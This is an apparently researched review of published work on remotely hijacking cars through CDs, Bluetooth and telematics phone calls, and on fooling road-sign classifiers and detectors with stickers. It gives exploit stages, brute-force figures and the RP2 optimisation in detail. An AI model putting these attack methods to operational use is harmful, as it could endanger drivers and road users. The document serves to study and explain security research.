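- **Short-range wireless.** The attacker places a transmitter somewhere between 5 and 300 metres from the car, depending on the channel. Bluetooth, remote keys and tyre-pressure sensors all belong here.
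- **Long-range wireless.** The signal travels more than a kilometre. Some channels broadcast to every car in range, such as digital and satellite radio. Others reach one particular car, above all the mobile-phone connection that many carmakers install for emergency calls and remote services.

The team then attacked at least one channel in each class. They report that every weakness they exploited gave them complete control over the car's systems, and they didn't pursue weaker attacks. They also rated how many cars each attack could reach and how much effort it took to develop:

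| Class | Way in | Can the victim notice? | Reach | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect physical | CD that replaces the media player's software | Yes | Small | Medium |
| Indirect physical | CD with a doctored song | Yes, the CD seems faulty | Medium | Medium to high |
| Indirect physical | Control of a mechanic's tool over the garage's network | No | Small | Low |
| Indirect physical | Infection of that tool, which then spreads | No | Viral | Low |
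| Short-range wireless | Bluetooth, through the driver's infected phone | No | Large | Low to medium |
| Short-range wireless | Bluetooth, by guessing the car's PIN | No | Small | Low to medium |
| Long-range wireless | Phone call to the car | No | Large | Medium to high |

The effort ratings are the team's own judgement, and "low" means low for people who do this for a living.

### A doctored CD

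The test car's media player was connected to the CAN bus, so an attacker who took over the CD player could reach everything else on the car's buses through the units that bridge them.

The researchers found two ways in. In one, the media player would recognise a disc containing a file with a certain name, show a cryptic message, and replace its own software with the contents of the disc unless the user pressed the right button. The carmaker used a different method for updates, so this one was probably left over in the supplier's code.

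The other way in was through a music file. The player's software could read several audio formats, and one of its file-reading routines made unsafe assumptions about the length of the data. This allowed a buffer overflow, the same kind of flaw that Ney and colleagues later deliberately added to their DNA software. It was hard to exploit because careless changes to nearby memory crashed the player, so the team had to write their own debugging tool. They eventually made a music file that played perfectly on a PC but sent CAN messages of their choice when played in the car. An attacker could put such a file on a file-sharing network and wait for somebody to burn it to a disc.

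The attack on the mechanic's tool could spread much further. Dealers used a device about the size of a paperback to connect a PC to the car's diagnostic port, often over the garage's Wi-Fi. The device didn't check who sent it instructions. The researchers wrote a program that took over one of these devices, infected each car that a mechanic connected to it, and spread to other devices nearby. The mechanic thus provided the physical access to the port that had seemed a weak assumption in the 2010 threat model.

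### Bluetooth

The car's telematics unit was the computer that handled both its mobile-phone link and the Bluetooth connection drivers used for hands-free calls. In the code that joined the Bluetooth software to the rest of the unit, the team counted more than 20 calls to strcpy, the same unsafe copying function found in DNA-analysis software. None of the calls were clearly safe, and the first one the team examined closely was exploitable.

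To use it, an attacker needs a device that has already paired with the car, such as the driver's phone. The researchers wrote an innocent-looking Android app that waited until the phone connected to a car of the right make and then delivered the attack. They didn't try to get the app into Google's app store, but malicious apps had got in before.

The attacker can also pair her own device. She needs the car's Bluetooth address, which she can pick up by radio when the driver starts the car while carrying a paired phone. She also needs a PIN. Normally the driver puts the car into pairing mode and reads the PIN off the dashboard, but this car responded to pairing requests at any time. A laptop could try eight or nine PINs a minute, so finding the right one would take about ten hours on average. In three trials it took 13.5 hours, 12.5 hours and 15 minutes. The driver would see no sign of this,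 and the new device wouldn't appear in the car's list of paired phones.

Staying within Bluetooth range of a running car for ten hours is hard, so trying PINs is a poor way to attack a particular person. It seems more practical for an attacker who doesn't care which car she gets into. If a thousand such cars leave a car park in a day and she tries PINs on all of them in parallel, she can expect to get into one within about a minute.

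### From a phone call to the brakes

The telematics unit can call for help after a crash. It sends data over an ordinary voice call, because voice coverage extends further than mobile data, and uses a software modem to turn the data into sound and back, much as home computers once did over telephone lines. The carmaker's call centre can ring the car in the same way, and so can anyone else who has the number.

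The attack passes through the car's architecture in five stages:

1. **The call.** The attacker rings the car and plays a tone that switches the call from voice to data. The unit has a silent mode for data calls, so the driver gets no sign that one is in progress.
2. **The identity check.** The unit uses a challenge and response, like the prototype defence for defibrillators. But the code that checks answers had a mistake. For roughly one challenge in 256, it accepted a wrong answer if the answer had a certain form. By the team's estimate, an attacker who keeps ringing gets past the check after about 128 calls.
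3. **The overflow.** The modem software could deliver messages of up to 1,024 bytes. The program that received them had been written on the assumption that no message would exceed about 100. A longer message causes a buffer overflow and gives the attacker control of the program.
4. **The download.** The attacker's first piece of code is small. It uses the unit's own mobile-data connection to fetch a larger program from the internet.
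5. **The bus.** The telematics unit is connected to all of the car's CAN buses. The attacker's program sends the brake commands that the team had found with a cable in 2010, and the brake controller has no means of telling that they came from the wrong unit.

The overflow happened at a level below the identity check, so in principle an attacker didn't need to pass the check. But the unit hung up on any caller who hadn't answered its challenge within 12 seconds, and the attack needed about 14, because the message had to be more than 300 bytes long and the phone link carried only about 21 bytes a second. So the researchers first passed the check and extended the time limit to 60 seconds, then called again and sent the whole message.

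They automated all this with a laptop. They then showed that the attack worked without using the car's replies. They saved it as an audio file on an iPod, dialled the car by hand from an office phone and played the file into the mouthpiece.

The claim that a phone call could release the brakes of a moving car combines two results. The researchers could control the telematics unit by phone, and they could control the brakes from the CAN bus. The 2011 paper doesn't describe a road test of the full attack, but the combination is convincing because the bus carries the same messages whichever unit sends them.

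### Theft, eavesdropping and the scale of an attack

Remote access answers half of the brake-line objection. The other half is why anyone would bother. Checkoway and colleagues set aside terrorism and cyberwar as too speculative and looked at theft and spying instead.

The researchers loaded compromised cars with a program that connected to an internet chat server and waited for commands. Two cars more than 1,000 miles apart joined the same channel and responded together to one command, which for safety only made their audio systems chime. Another version of the program periodically posted the car's location on Twitter, and a third recorded conversations in the cabin through the hands-free microphone and sent them over the internet.

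To demonstrate a theft, the researchers had the telematics unit unlock the doors, start the engine, release the gear lever and bypass the immobiliser, so that an accomplice with no technical skill could get in and drive. The accomplice drove only a short way forwards and backwards because the researchers didn't want to break the steering lock. They imagined a thief who rings thousands of cars, has each one report its location and identification number (which gives the make, model and year), and sells other thieves access to individual cars.

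None of this is possible by cutting brake lines. A saboteur has to cut them one car at a time, and doing so doesn't help a burglar find expensive cars. The critics were right, though, that sabotage may still be easier for someone who wants to hurt one particular driver.

### Flaws where suppliers' code met

The researchers found that "virtually all" of the weaknesses lay at the boundary between code from different organisations. One flaw was in the code that connected Airbiquity's modem software to the rest of the telematics unit. The programmers of that code seem not to have understood how long a message the modem could deliver. The team found no flaw in the modem software itself. The Bluetooth flaw was also in connecting code, written around a widely used Bluetooth package. The mechanic's tool was vulnerable where the supplier's own configuration protocol connected to standard Linux scripts.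 The carmaker was apparently unaware that its media player could still install software from a CD.

Carmakers bought software the way they bought mechanical parts. They wrote a specification, and a supplier delivered a finished unit. Often the carmaker never saw the source code, which suppliers regarded as their competitive advantage. A supplier could test its unit against the specification, but nobody could check an assumption that the specification left out. Kohno told Communications of the ACM that outsourcing made it hard "for even the manufacturer to have that holistic view".

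This is a good explanation of the cases it covers, but it rests on a handful of flaws in one model of car. It fits the faulty identity check less well, because accepting wrong answers looks like a programming error inside one component. So does that component's poor random-number generator, which restarted from the same value each time the unit was switched on. The modem attack relied on both a mistake at a boundary and a mistake inside a component.

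Checkoway and colleagues suggested repairs that they admitted were not new. The car could pair with a phone only when the driver had put it into pairing mode. It could treat an incoming call only as a signal to wake up, and then ring the call centre itself. Programmers could stop using strcpy. Checkoway and colleagues thought carmakers hadn't done these things because nobody had been attacking cars. The brake-line objection had been a sound design assumption for decades, because anyone near enough to tamper with a car's computers was also near enough to do harm by hand. It stopped being sound when carmakers added a phone, which gave attackers a way to reach those computers from a distance.

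### How far the results reach

The team ran all its experiments on two cars of the same model. The manufacturer built between 100,000 and 200,000 cars of that model in the year in question, so the weaknesses mattered beyond the two test cars, but the team couldn't say how many other models shared them. Manufacturers often build several models on one platform, which would help an attacker. But the team also found units from different model years that did the same job with completely different code, because the carmaker had changed suppliers.

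The attackers were also unusually skilled. Scientific American reported that Savage, Kohno and their colleagues were careful to describe their success as the result of several years of work, not a sign that cars had suddenly become vulnerable. They ruined a number of CD players, and decoding the modem's signals took signal-processing skills that people who take software apart don't usually have. Kohno said the large number of components was one of the biggest difficulties.

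This is only partly reassuring, because the years of work had to be done just once for each model of car, and playing the finished audio file into a telephone took no expertise. A better reason for calm was that no attack was known outside the laboratory and that thieves had easier methods.

Carmakers responded that their own vehicles were safe. A Ford manager told Scientific American that the company's SYNC system had a firewall and kept the entertainment network separate from the one that controlled the car. The researchers hadn't tested a Ford, but they had found that separate networks were not much of an obstacle in the car they did test.

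### The Jeep

The team withheld the model of the car and most of the technical details, which left outsiders with little to build on. Charlie Miller, then a security engineer at Twitter, and Chris Valasek of the security company IOActive set out to change this. They first attacked a Ford Escape and a Toyota Prius by cable, and published their tools and the exact messages they used. Although the Impala had been taken over by phone two years earlier, Toyota raised the old objection again in 2013, replying that its concern was wireless hacking from outside the vehicle and that it believed its systems were "robust and secure".

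So in 2015 they took control of a 2014 Jeep Cherokee wirelessly. *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*, a notice from the FBI's internet crime centre (IC3), stressed that the vehicle was unaltered and came straight from a dealer, and that the study took several months. During a test drive for *Wired* magazine, the pair cut the transmission and later disabled the brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch, according to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

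The attack on the Jeep followed a similar route to the one on the Impala. Valasek and Miller reached the Jeep's entertainment system over the mobile network, through a service that should never have accepted outside connections. The entertainment system was connected to both CAN buses, but its main processor couldn't send messages on them directly. A second chip did that, so the researchers had to replace its software before they could send whatever messages they liked. They didn't need modem tones or a voice call, because by 2014 the car was connected to the internet.

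Attackers could also target the Jeep's steering, which they couldn't do with the Impala. The Jeep could park itself, so its steering took commands from the bus. Checkoway and colleagues list steering among the last functions that computers didn't yet control in most cars, though a subheading in Scientific American had credited the earlier team with taking it over.

Valasek and Miller had compared the designs of many vehicles and chosen the Jeep because it was among the three that looked easiest to attack, so their success doesn't show how an average car of 2014 would have fared. Even on the Jeep, they could disable the brakes only at low speed, because they relied on a diagnostic command that lets mechanics bleed the brakes, and most units ignore diagnostic commands above five to ten miles per hour.

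Sending false ordinary messages was also difficult because the car's real units kept sending their own. When the Jeep's brake controller received both the attackers' command to brake and the real unit's messages not to, it switched off the collision-prevention system. The Prius had followed whichever message came more often. To steer the Jeep, Valasek and Miller first had to use a diagnostic command to stop the real parking unit from sending messages, so this attack also worked only at low speed.

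## Stickers that make a classifier misread a stop sign

The attacks on the Impala and the Jeep all ended with false messages on the car's internal network. Someone can also make a car that drives by camera go wrong by changing what the camera sees, even when the car's computers work as their makers intended. Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) stuck black and white rectangles on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 positions for *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*. Their neural network classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign every time.

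Researchers from several institutions did this work. Ivan Evtimov, Earlence Fernandes and Kohno were at UW, Kevin Eykholt and Atul Prakash at the University of Michigan, Bo Li and Dawn Song at the University of California, Berkeley, and Amir Rahmati at Samsung Research America and Stony Brook University. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues published the final version, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference. It added tests on household objects.

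The attacker in their threat model wants the classifier to give one particular wrong answer, which makes this a targeted attack. It is also a white-box attack, because she knows the classifier's internals. She can alter only the surface of the sign, not the camera, the software or the scenery behind the sign. The team ruled out access to the software because an attacker who could edit the digital image could just replace it and wouldn't need stickers. Her changes to the sign may be visible, but they should not make people suspicious.

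### What printers and cameras destroy

Until 2016, researchers who attacked neural networks with tiny changes to an image assumed that the attacker could give the model a digital file directly. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether such attacks also work through a camera. They altered photographs to fool Inception v3, a widely used image classifier, printed them on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone.

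Their simplest method calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the model's error, then moves every pixel by the same small amount in that direction. The largest step they printed was 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, which people see as faint noise, if at all. The model correctly labelled 36.4 percent of phone photos of these prints, compared with 79.8 percent for prints of the unaltered images, even though the researchers had made no allowance for the camera.

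A more refined method, which takes many small steps towards the label that the model considers least likely, survived printing and photographing much less well. The model labelled only 1 percent of the digital files correctly, but 60 percent of the photographed prints. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that the refined method relies on subtler patterns, which the printer and camera are more likely to destroy.

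In *Accessorize to a Crime*, a 2016 study of face recognition, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues fooled a model digitally by changing each pixel of a face by 1.7 on average. Printing a perturbation and scanning it back in produced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, more than 13 times the change made in the digital attack.

A road sign is harder to attack than a photograph on a desk. Evtimov and colleagues listed four obstacles:

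- The viewpoint and the light keep changing. A car sees the same sign from many distances and angles, in all weathers, and the perturbation has to work in most of those images.
- The attacker doesn't control the background. Digital attacks usually alter the whole image, including whatever stands behind the object.
- Cameras have limits. A change too small for people to notice may also be too small for the camera to record.
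- Printers can't produce every colour, so the sticker that comes out of the printer differs from the one the attacker computed.

Kurakin and colleagues had avoided much of this by printing whole pictures, including the background, and pointing the phone almost straight at the page under normal indoor lighting. A busy photograph also hides small changes better than a plain red octagon with one word on it. In 2017, Lu and colleagues printed road-sign images with imperceptible perturbations. The attack failed, and they concluded that adversarial examples were not effective in the physical world.

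### The RP2 objective, term by term

Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2, is the algorithm that the team wrote to overcome these obstacles. It starts from the ordinary digital attack on a single image. In slightly simplified notation, x is the image, δ is the perturbation, t is the label the attacker wants, and f is the model, which returns a probability for every label. The attacker looks for the δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

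J(f(x + δ), t) + λ‖δ‖

J is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from t. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to t. If that probability is 1 percent, the loss is about 4.6, and at 80 percent it is about 0.2. The second term, ‖δ‖, measures the size of the perturbation, and the constant λ sets how heavily that size counts relative to the loss. Raising λ makes the perturbation fainter, so people are less likely to notice it, but it is also less likely to work.

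RP2 keeps the perturbation, δ, on the sign by multiplying it by a mask, M. The mask is a grid the same size as the image, with ones where the attacker may change something and zeros everywhere else, so M·δ is zero across the background. The mask can also confine the changes to part of the sign, which is how the team turned a perturbation into stickers.

A perturbation computed for one photograph tends to work only on that photograph. RP2 therefore replaces the single image x with many images x<sub>i</sub> of the same kind of sign and minimises the average loss over all of them. Some are real photographs taken from different distances and angles and in different light. The rest are synthetic images that the software makes by cropping a photograph at random, changing its brightness or distorting its shape. The real photographs capture effects that are hard to simulate, and the synthetic images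 fill the gaps between them with little extra work. In the 2017 version, the team used 34 photographs to make each poster, none of them from the data used to train or test the classifier.

If the sign is tilted in a photograph, a sticker on it would be tilted too. An alignment function, A<sub>i</sub>, therefore gives the perturbation the same rotation or distortion as the sign in image i.

RP2 takes its printability term from Sharif and colleagues, who called it the non-printability score (NPS). They printed a palette of colours, photographed it to see which colours the printer had produced, and reduced the result to 30 representative colours. The score for any colour is the product of its distances from all the printable colours, so a colour that exactly matches one of them scores zero. For a printer that could produce only black (0) and white (1), a mid-grey of 0.5 would score 0.5 × 0.5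 = 0.25, a pale grey of 0.9 would score 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and white would score 0. Adding up the scores over the perturbation steers the optimiser away from colours that would change in the printer.

With all the terms in place, the attacker minimises:

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS(δ) + average over i of J(f(x<sub>i</sub> + A<sub>i</sub>(M·δ)), t)

A standard optimisation program solves this by starting with some δ, calculating how a small change to each value would raise or lower the total, adjusting δ accordingly, and repeating. The result is a single perturbation for all the views, so the same sticker has to work at both 5 and 40 feet.

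The mask deals with the background, the average with viewpoint and light, and the score with the printer. No term accounts for the camera's inability to detect small changes. The team handled that obstacle mainly by allowing visible changes large enough for a camera to record.

### Placing the stickers

Evtimov and colleagues tried three disguises. For the first, they let the perturbation cover the whole stop sign, printed the altered sign as a full-size poster, cut it out and laid it over a real sign. Because the perturbation was spread over so many pixels, each needed only a small change, and the result looked like a faded sign. But a careful observer might notice the paper covering the sign.

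Stickers are easier to put up than a poster. Drivers often see graffiti on signs, so an attacker can disguise a large change as ordinary vandalism. The team's second mask was shaped like the words "LOVE" and "HATE". It worked less reliably than the poster, probably because the team chose the position of the letters for their appearance, without knowing which parts of the sign influenced the classifier most.

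For the third disguise, they let the algorithm find those parts first:

1. They ran RP2 with a mask over the whole sign, but measured the size of the perturbation with the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes. This measure favours a solution that changes a few places a lot and leaves the rest alone.
2. They looked at where the changes had gathered, which was in several small regions of the sign.
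3. They drew rectangular masks over those regions and ran RP2 again to compute what to put there.

The rectangles came out solid black and solid white. They covered so little area that the optimiser had to change each pixel as much as possible, and black and white are the extreme pixel values. The team called the pattern abstract art.

To make the stickers, the researchers printed the whole sign at its real size, cut out the rectangles, and used the rest of the print as a stencil to position them. Ordinary white paper didn't look fully white on camera, so they switched to photo paper, which reflects more light. The stickers also partly disappeared when software shrank the photographs to the classifier's input size of only 32 by 32 pixels. A stop sign is 76 cm across, so even if it fills such an image, each pixel covers more than 2 cm of the sign, and the edge of a narrow sticker blends into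 the red around it. To compensate, the researchers made the stickers larger than the computed ones. The success rates therefore reflect both the algorithm and these manual adjustments.

Evtimov and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that people would take the stickers for vandalism, because defaced signs are common. Nobody tested this assumption, and the researchers said that confirming it might need user studies.

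### The lab test and the drive-by test

The researchers couldn't find a publicly available classifier for US road signs, so they trained one on LISA, a collection of US sign images. This classifier, LISA-CNN, distinguishes 17 kinds of sign and labelled 91 percent of its test images correctly. For a second target, they trained a publicly available design on a German collection, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). They had no German stop signs for their experiments, so they replaced the collection's stop sign images with US ones. The resulting classifier, GTSRB-CNN, correctly labelled 95.7 percent of its test images and 99.4 percent of the team's own 181 photographs of stop signs.

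There was no standard way to test a physical attack either, and the team proposed one with two stages. In the lab test, a researcher photographs the sign from 15 fixed positions between 5 and 40 feet away (about 1.5 to 12 metres). At 5 feet, the angles run from straight on to 60 degrees. The range narrows with distance, and from 25 feet onwards all the photographs are straight on.

In the drive-by test, a smartphone mounted on a car recorded video from about 250 feet away until the car passed the sign. The team drove at up to 20 mph in a straight line through a mostly empty car park while one of them held up the sign. They classified every tenth frame, because a self-driving car would probably also sample frames and act on the majority answer. Classifying every fifteenth frame instead made no significant difference.

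Each test also includes an unaltered sign under the same conditions. The success rate counts only positions where the classifier gets that clean sign right:

success rate = (positions where the clean sign gets its true label and the altered sign gets the attacker's label) ÷ (positions where the clean sign gets its true label)

Without this condition, an attacker could take credit for mistakes that the classifier would have made anyway.

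For the abstract stickers on GTSRB-CNN, the attacker wanted the label "Speed Limit 80", a German limit in kilometres per hour. The model classified the clean sign correctly at all 15 positions, so all 15 count towards the success rate. It labelled the altered sign "Speed Limit 80" at 12 of them, a success rate of 12 ÷ 15, or 80 percent. The other three labels were "Keep Right" at 5 feet and 45 degrees, and "Stop" at 15 degrees from both 10 and 15 feet. If the model had misclassified the clean sign at 40 feet, that position would have dropped out of both the numerator and the denominator, leaving 11 ÷ 14, or 78.6 percent.

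"Keep Right" counts as a failure here because the attacker wanted a different label, though a car using that label would still miss the stop sign. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, and by that measure the stickers worked at 13 of the 15 positions.

The full results, with the share of lab photographs and drive-by frames that got the attacker's chosen label:

| Classifier | Altered object | Attacker's label | Lab | Drive-by |
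|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | Stop sign under a poster | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 37 of 37 (100%) |
| LISA-CNN | Stop sign with graffiti stickers | Speed Limit 45 | 10 of 15 (66.67%) | not tested |
| LISA-CNN | Stop sign with abstract stickers | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 28 of 33 (84.8%) |
| LISA-CNN | Right Turn sign under a poster | Stop | 11 of 15 (73.33%) | not tested |
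| GTSRB-CNN | Stop sign with abstract stickers | Speed Limit 80 | 12 of 15 (80%) | 28 of 32 (87.5%) |
| Inception-v3 | Microwave with a sticker | Phone | 9 of 10 (90%) | not tested |
| Inception-v3 | Coffee mug with a sticker | Cash machine | 10 of 14 (71.4%) | not tested |

In the drive-by tests, the abstract stickers failed only when the car was less than about 5 feet from the sign. At 20 mph a car covers that distance in under a fifth of a second, so a correct answer comes too late to help. In the lab, the graffiti stickers also failed only at close range. All five failures were within 10 feet, and the attack succeeded at all seven positions from 15 feet outwards. Since a car has to recognise a stop sign from more than 10 feet away, the 66.67 percent success rate may understate how well the graffiti would work on a road.

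The percentages count the top label however small its lead, and some of the results were close. LISA-CNN gave the clean stop sign an average probability of 96.8 percent. With the abstract stickers, its average for "Speed Limit 45" was 62.4 percent, and at 5 feet and 45 degrees the wrong label led by only 37 percent to 31. The Right Turn sign results were closer still. The team had altered only the arrow, as faintly as they could, and at one position the model gave "Stop" and "Yield" 13 percent each. The changes seem to have made the model uncertain more than they made it read the sign as a stop sign, but it gave the wrong label at all 15 positions.

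### Glasses, a turtle and other physical attacks

RP2 borrows much from work by Sharif and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina, who printed patterned spectacle frames for about $0.22 a pair. People who wore the frames fooled face-recognition models. The team's formula sums the loss over a set of photographs of the wearer, includes the printability score, and confines the changes to the frames, much as RP2 uses a mask to limit where its changes go. It also has one term that RP2 lacks, which penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels because cameras record those badly.

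When three of the researchers wore the glasses, the models failed to identify them in 80 to 100 percent of the photographs. Impersonating a particular person was less predictable. One researcher passed as the actor John Malkovich in every photograph, while another passed as the politician Colin Powell in only 16 percent. All the tests took place in a room without exterior windows, with the wearer at a fixed distance and keeping a neutral expression. Those conditions are fairly similar to what a camera at an office door would face, but a car needs to recognise signs in far more varied ones.

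The 2017 version of the stop-sign paper calls RP2 "the first algorithm that generates physical adversarial examples". This is too broad, since the same paper describes the glasses, an earlier physical example. It is safer to say that Evtimov and colleagues made a perturbation that kept working across large changes in distance and angle, and that they tested it outdoors from a moving car.

At about the same time, *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye and colleagues, 2017) presented another method that averages over views, called Expectation Over Transformation. The attacker chooses a range of possible changes to the object, such as rotation or different lighting, and looks for a perturbation that works on average across the range. Athalye and colleagues included the rendering of a 3D model among those changes, so a computer could generate the views, whereas RP2 relied partly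 on real photographs. They then 3D-printed the objects. The best known is a turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle, which the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) also describes.

According to the history in *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), these two papers together answered Lu and colleagues' claim that physical attacks fail under realistic conditions. Two groups separately arrived at nearly the same averaging step, which is good evidence that the step works and doesn't depend on a peculiarity of road signs.

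*Adversarial camera stickers* also points out that both methods require the attacker to visibly alter every object she wants the model to get wrong. Its own attack instead puts a sticker with faint dots on the camera lens. The stop-sign team's threat model excludes this, because their attacker can't reach the camera.

Later work suggests that attackers may not need visible changes. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeats Kurakin and colleagues' experiment with six images and a newer phone. Printing again destroyed perturbations computed by ordinary methods, and the paper identifies it as the main obstacle. Its improved method calculates the loss from the model's output on a photograph of the printed image. No exact formula describes how a printer and a camera change each pixel, so the method treats them as changing nothing when it decides how to adjust the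 image. In many cases the model then misclassified every photograph, though no pixel had been changed by more than 16 levels out of 255. The experiment used flat printouts, and a roadside sign is a harder target.

### Limits of the stop-sign results

Evtimov and colleagues trained both road-sign classifiers themselves and knew everything about them. Carmakers don't publish the internals of their systems, so a real attacker would probably have to rely on transfer, which means building an attack on one model and using it against another. Transfer often works with digital images. Kurakin and colleagues had also shown that some of their printed images fooled a phone app running a different model, but they didn't measure how often. Evtimov's team didn't test transfer. They computed separate stickers for LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, so their results don't show whether one set would fool both, and they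 left black-box attacks as an open question.

The tests with the microwave and the mug partly answer this objection. In them, RP2 also fooled Inception-v3, a standard model built by other people, with many more labels than LISA-CNN's 17. This makes it unlikely that the attack worked only because the team's own classifiers were small or badly trained. But the team had full access to Inception-v3's internals and tested the objects at shorter distances than the signs, with the mug never more than 32 inches from the camera.

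The samples were small. Even if the 15 lab positions had been a random sample of everything a car might see, 15 successes out of 15 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 18 percent. The team chose the positions, however, and photographed only one sign. The drive-by figures for each attack come from two consecutive videos, and frames from the same video resemble one another, so 33 frames provide less evidence than 33 separate encounters. The team tested in indoor and outdoor light but didn't vary the lighting systematically, and the car never went faster than 20 mph.

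Cropping is the most serious limit on how much control the attacker has. In these experiments a researcher cropped every image by hand so that it matched the photographs RP2 had worked from. A car's software wouldn't crop so consistently. In a later check with the abstract stickers, the team used random crops that were guaranteed to contain at least most of the sign:

| Classifier | Attacker's label | Any wrong label |
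|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | 70% | 90% |
| GTSRB-CNN | 60% | 100% |

In the lab, with careful cropping, the targeted attack had succeeded 100 percent of the time on LISA-CNN and 80 percent on GTSRB-CNN. So when the crop shifts, an attacker who needs the classifier to read "Speed Limit 45" succeeds much less often, while one who only needs it to miss the stop sign succeeds almost as often as before.

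Random crops still require something to find the sign first. In a car, that is usually the job of an object detector, a model that finds and labels the objects in a scene. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, a later paper by Song, Eykholt and colleagues, reports that the team had to modify RP2 before it worked on detectors. The researchers didn't claim to have fooled a car. In a Q&A posted with the 2017 paper, they acknowledged that real self-driving cars might not be vulnerable to this kind of attack, according to a UC San Diego news item about Kohno, a former student there.

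## From a misread image to a car that fails to stop

A misread stop sign leads to a collision only if the error survives everything else that the car's software does before the car reaches the junction. In outline, a car that drives by camera takes five steps:

1. **Detect.** The object detector finds a region of the scene that probably contains a sign.
2. **Classify.** It gives that region a label, such as "stop sign".
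3. **Track.** A tracker links the detections from one video frame to the next, so that one missed frame doesn't erase the sign.
4. **Plan.** The planner decides that the car should stop at the line.
5. **Brake.** The car slows down, and it has to start early enough to stop in time.

The stop-sign team had tested only classification, on images cropped by hand.

### Detectors and the cropping objection

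That October, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign ran two off-the-shelf detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLO, on the stop-sign team's own photographs and videos. They reported the tests in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions of the image and then labels each one. YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once", predicts regions and labels in a single pass, which is faster.

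Both detectors found every altered sign pictured in the stop-sign paper. In the videos, they detected the posters and the stickered signs about as well as ordinary stop signs. The stop-sign team supplied full-resolution videos on request, and the detectors found the signs in those too. Lu and colleagues thought the result was so clear that significance tests were pointless.

They blamed the cropping. Cropping each image tightly to the sign and rescaling it to 32 by 32 pixels leaves signs 40 feet and 5 feet away nearly the same size and in the same place. The classifier then handles far less variation than the camera recorded, so the stickers' success at many distances may have been less impressive than it looked.

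A detector's boxes are much less accurate. Researchers score a box by dividing the area it shares with the correct box by the total area the two cover, and a common test accepts any score of 0.5 or more. A box of the right size passes this test even if it sits a third of the sign's width too far to one side. To fool a detector, a pattern has to work wherever it falls within the box. YOLO also bases each prediction on at least 64 by 64 pixels, and it uses the sign's surroundings, which the cropping had removed.

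The Illinois group had already tested the effect of distance in July. For *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) printed altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 29 percent of the prints altered by one method, compared with 65 percent of the clean prints. At 1.5 metres the figures were 27 and 28 percent, so the alteration made almost no difference. A coarser pattern worked better at 1.5 metres than at 0.5, which suggests that each pattern works best at a particular distance. Unlike RP2, the methods that produced these patterns did not average over many views.

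The October test is good evidence that those particular signs didn't fool those detectors. It is weaker evidence for the explanation, because it changed two things at once. The stickers were tested on detectors instead of classifiers, and on models other than the one the team had computed them for. They might have failed on a different classifier as well. In the stop-sign team's own check with random crops, the classifiers still nearly always got the sign wrong, which suggests that inaccurate boxes are only part of the explanation.

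Lu and colleagues also found the original result puzzling in theory. A classifier that does well on ordinary images can't make many mistakes on images like them. Yet for a sticker to work across a range of distances and angles, the classifier must misread every view in that range. Perhaps a network trained on many views of each object learns to treat them all alike, so that if it misreads one, it misreads the rest. Lu and colleagues preferred the simpler explanation that cropping had removed most of the variation. They claimed only that nobody had yet produced a physical object that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

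### Hiding the sign from a detector

Both groups produced one within about two months. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), three of the four Illinois researchers, computed patterns for a whole stop sign from videos of a camera approaching real ones. All three patterns they made worked reliably when inserted digitally into the videos. The researchers then printed the patterns, stuck them on a real sign and drove past.

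Only the most extreme pattern still worked well. Faster R-CNN detected the sign with that pattern in 78 of 209 frames (37 percent), compared with 151 of 205 (74 percent) for a clean sign nearby. With the first of the milder patterns, it detected the altered sign in 65 percent of frames and the clean one in 58 percent. The clean signs were smaller, so these comparisons probably understate the attack's effect a little. Changes confined to a small part of the sign mostly failed even when made digitally. Lu and colleagues suggested that the detector's step of finding a bounding box acts as a natural defence.

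The stop-sign team had more success with stickers. In the blog post *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, published at the end of December, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) reported that YOLO missed their stickered sign until the camera was 3 to 4 feet away. They added that a real self-driving car would miss it too and might crash. The full paper, published the next year at WOOT, a workshop on attack techniques, makes more cautious claims. Florian Tramèr of Stanford University had joined the team by then.

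Song and colleagues gave up the aim of producing a chosen wrong label. In their "disappearance attack", the detector simply shouldn't report a stop sign. This required a new loss. YOLO v2 divides an image into a 19 by 19 grid and proposes five boxes for each cell, which makes 1,805 boxes, and it reports a stop sign if even one of them scores above a threshold. The new loss is the highest of these scores:

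J<sub>d</sub>(x) = the maximum, over every cell s and box b, of P(stop sign in box b of cell s)

The optimiser minimises the maximum score across all the boxes, so it always works on the box that currently scores highest. An average wouldn't work, because if one box scored 0.9 and all the others scored zero, the average would be about 0.0005 but YOLO would still report the sign. The Illinois group used the same kind of maximum against Faster R-CNN.

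The team also changed the simulated views. Early attacks failed when the sign moved within the picture, because a different part of the grid then handled it and its surroundings were different. The optimiser therefore put the sign at a new random position and rotation in every round. The original RP2 had relied on photographs for rotation, but the team now simulated it because lining up a pattern with a sign in many photographs is laborious.

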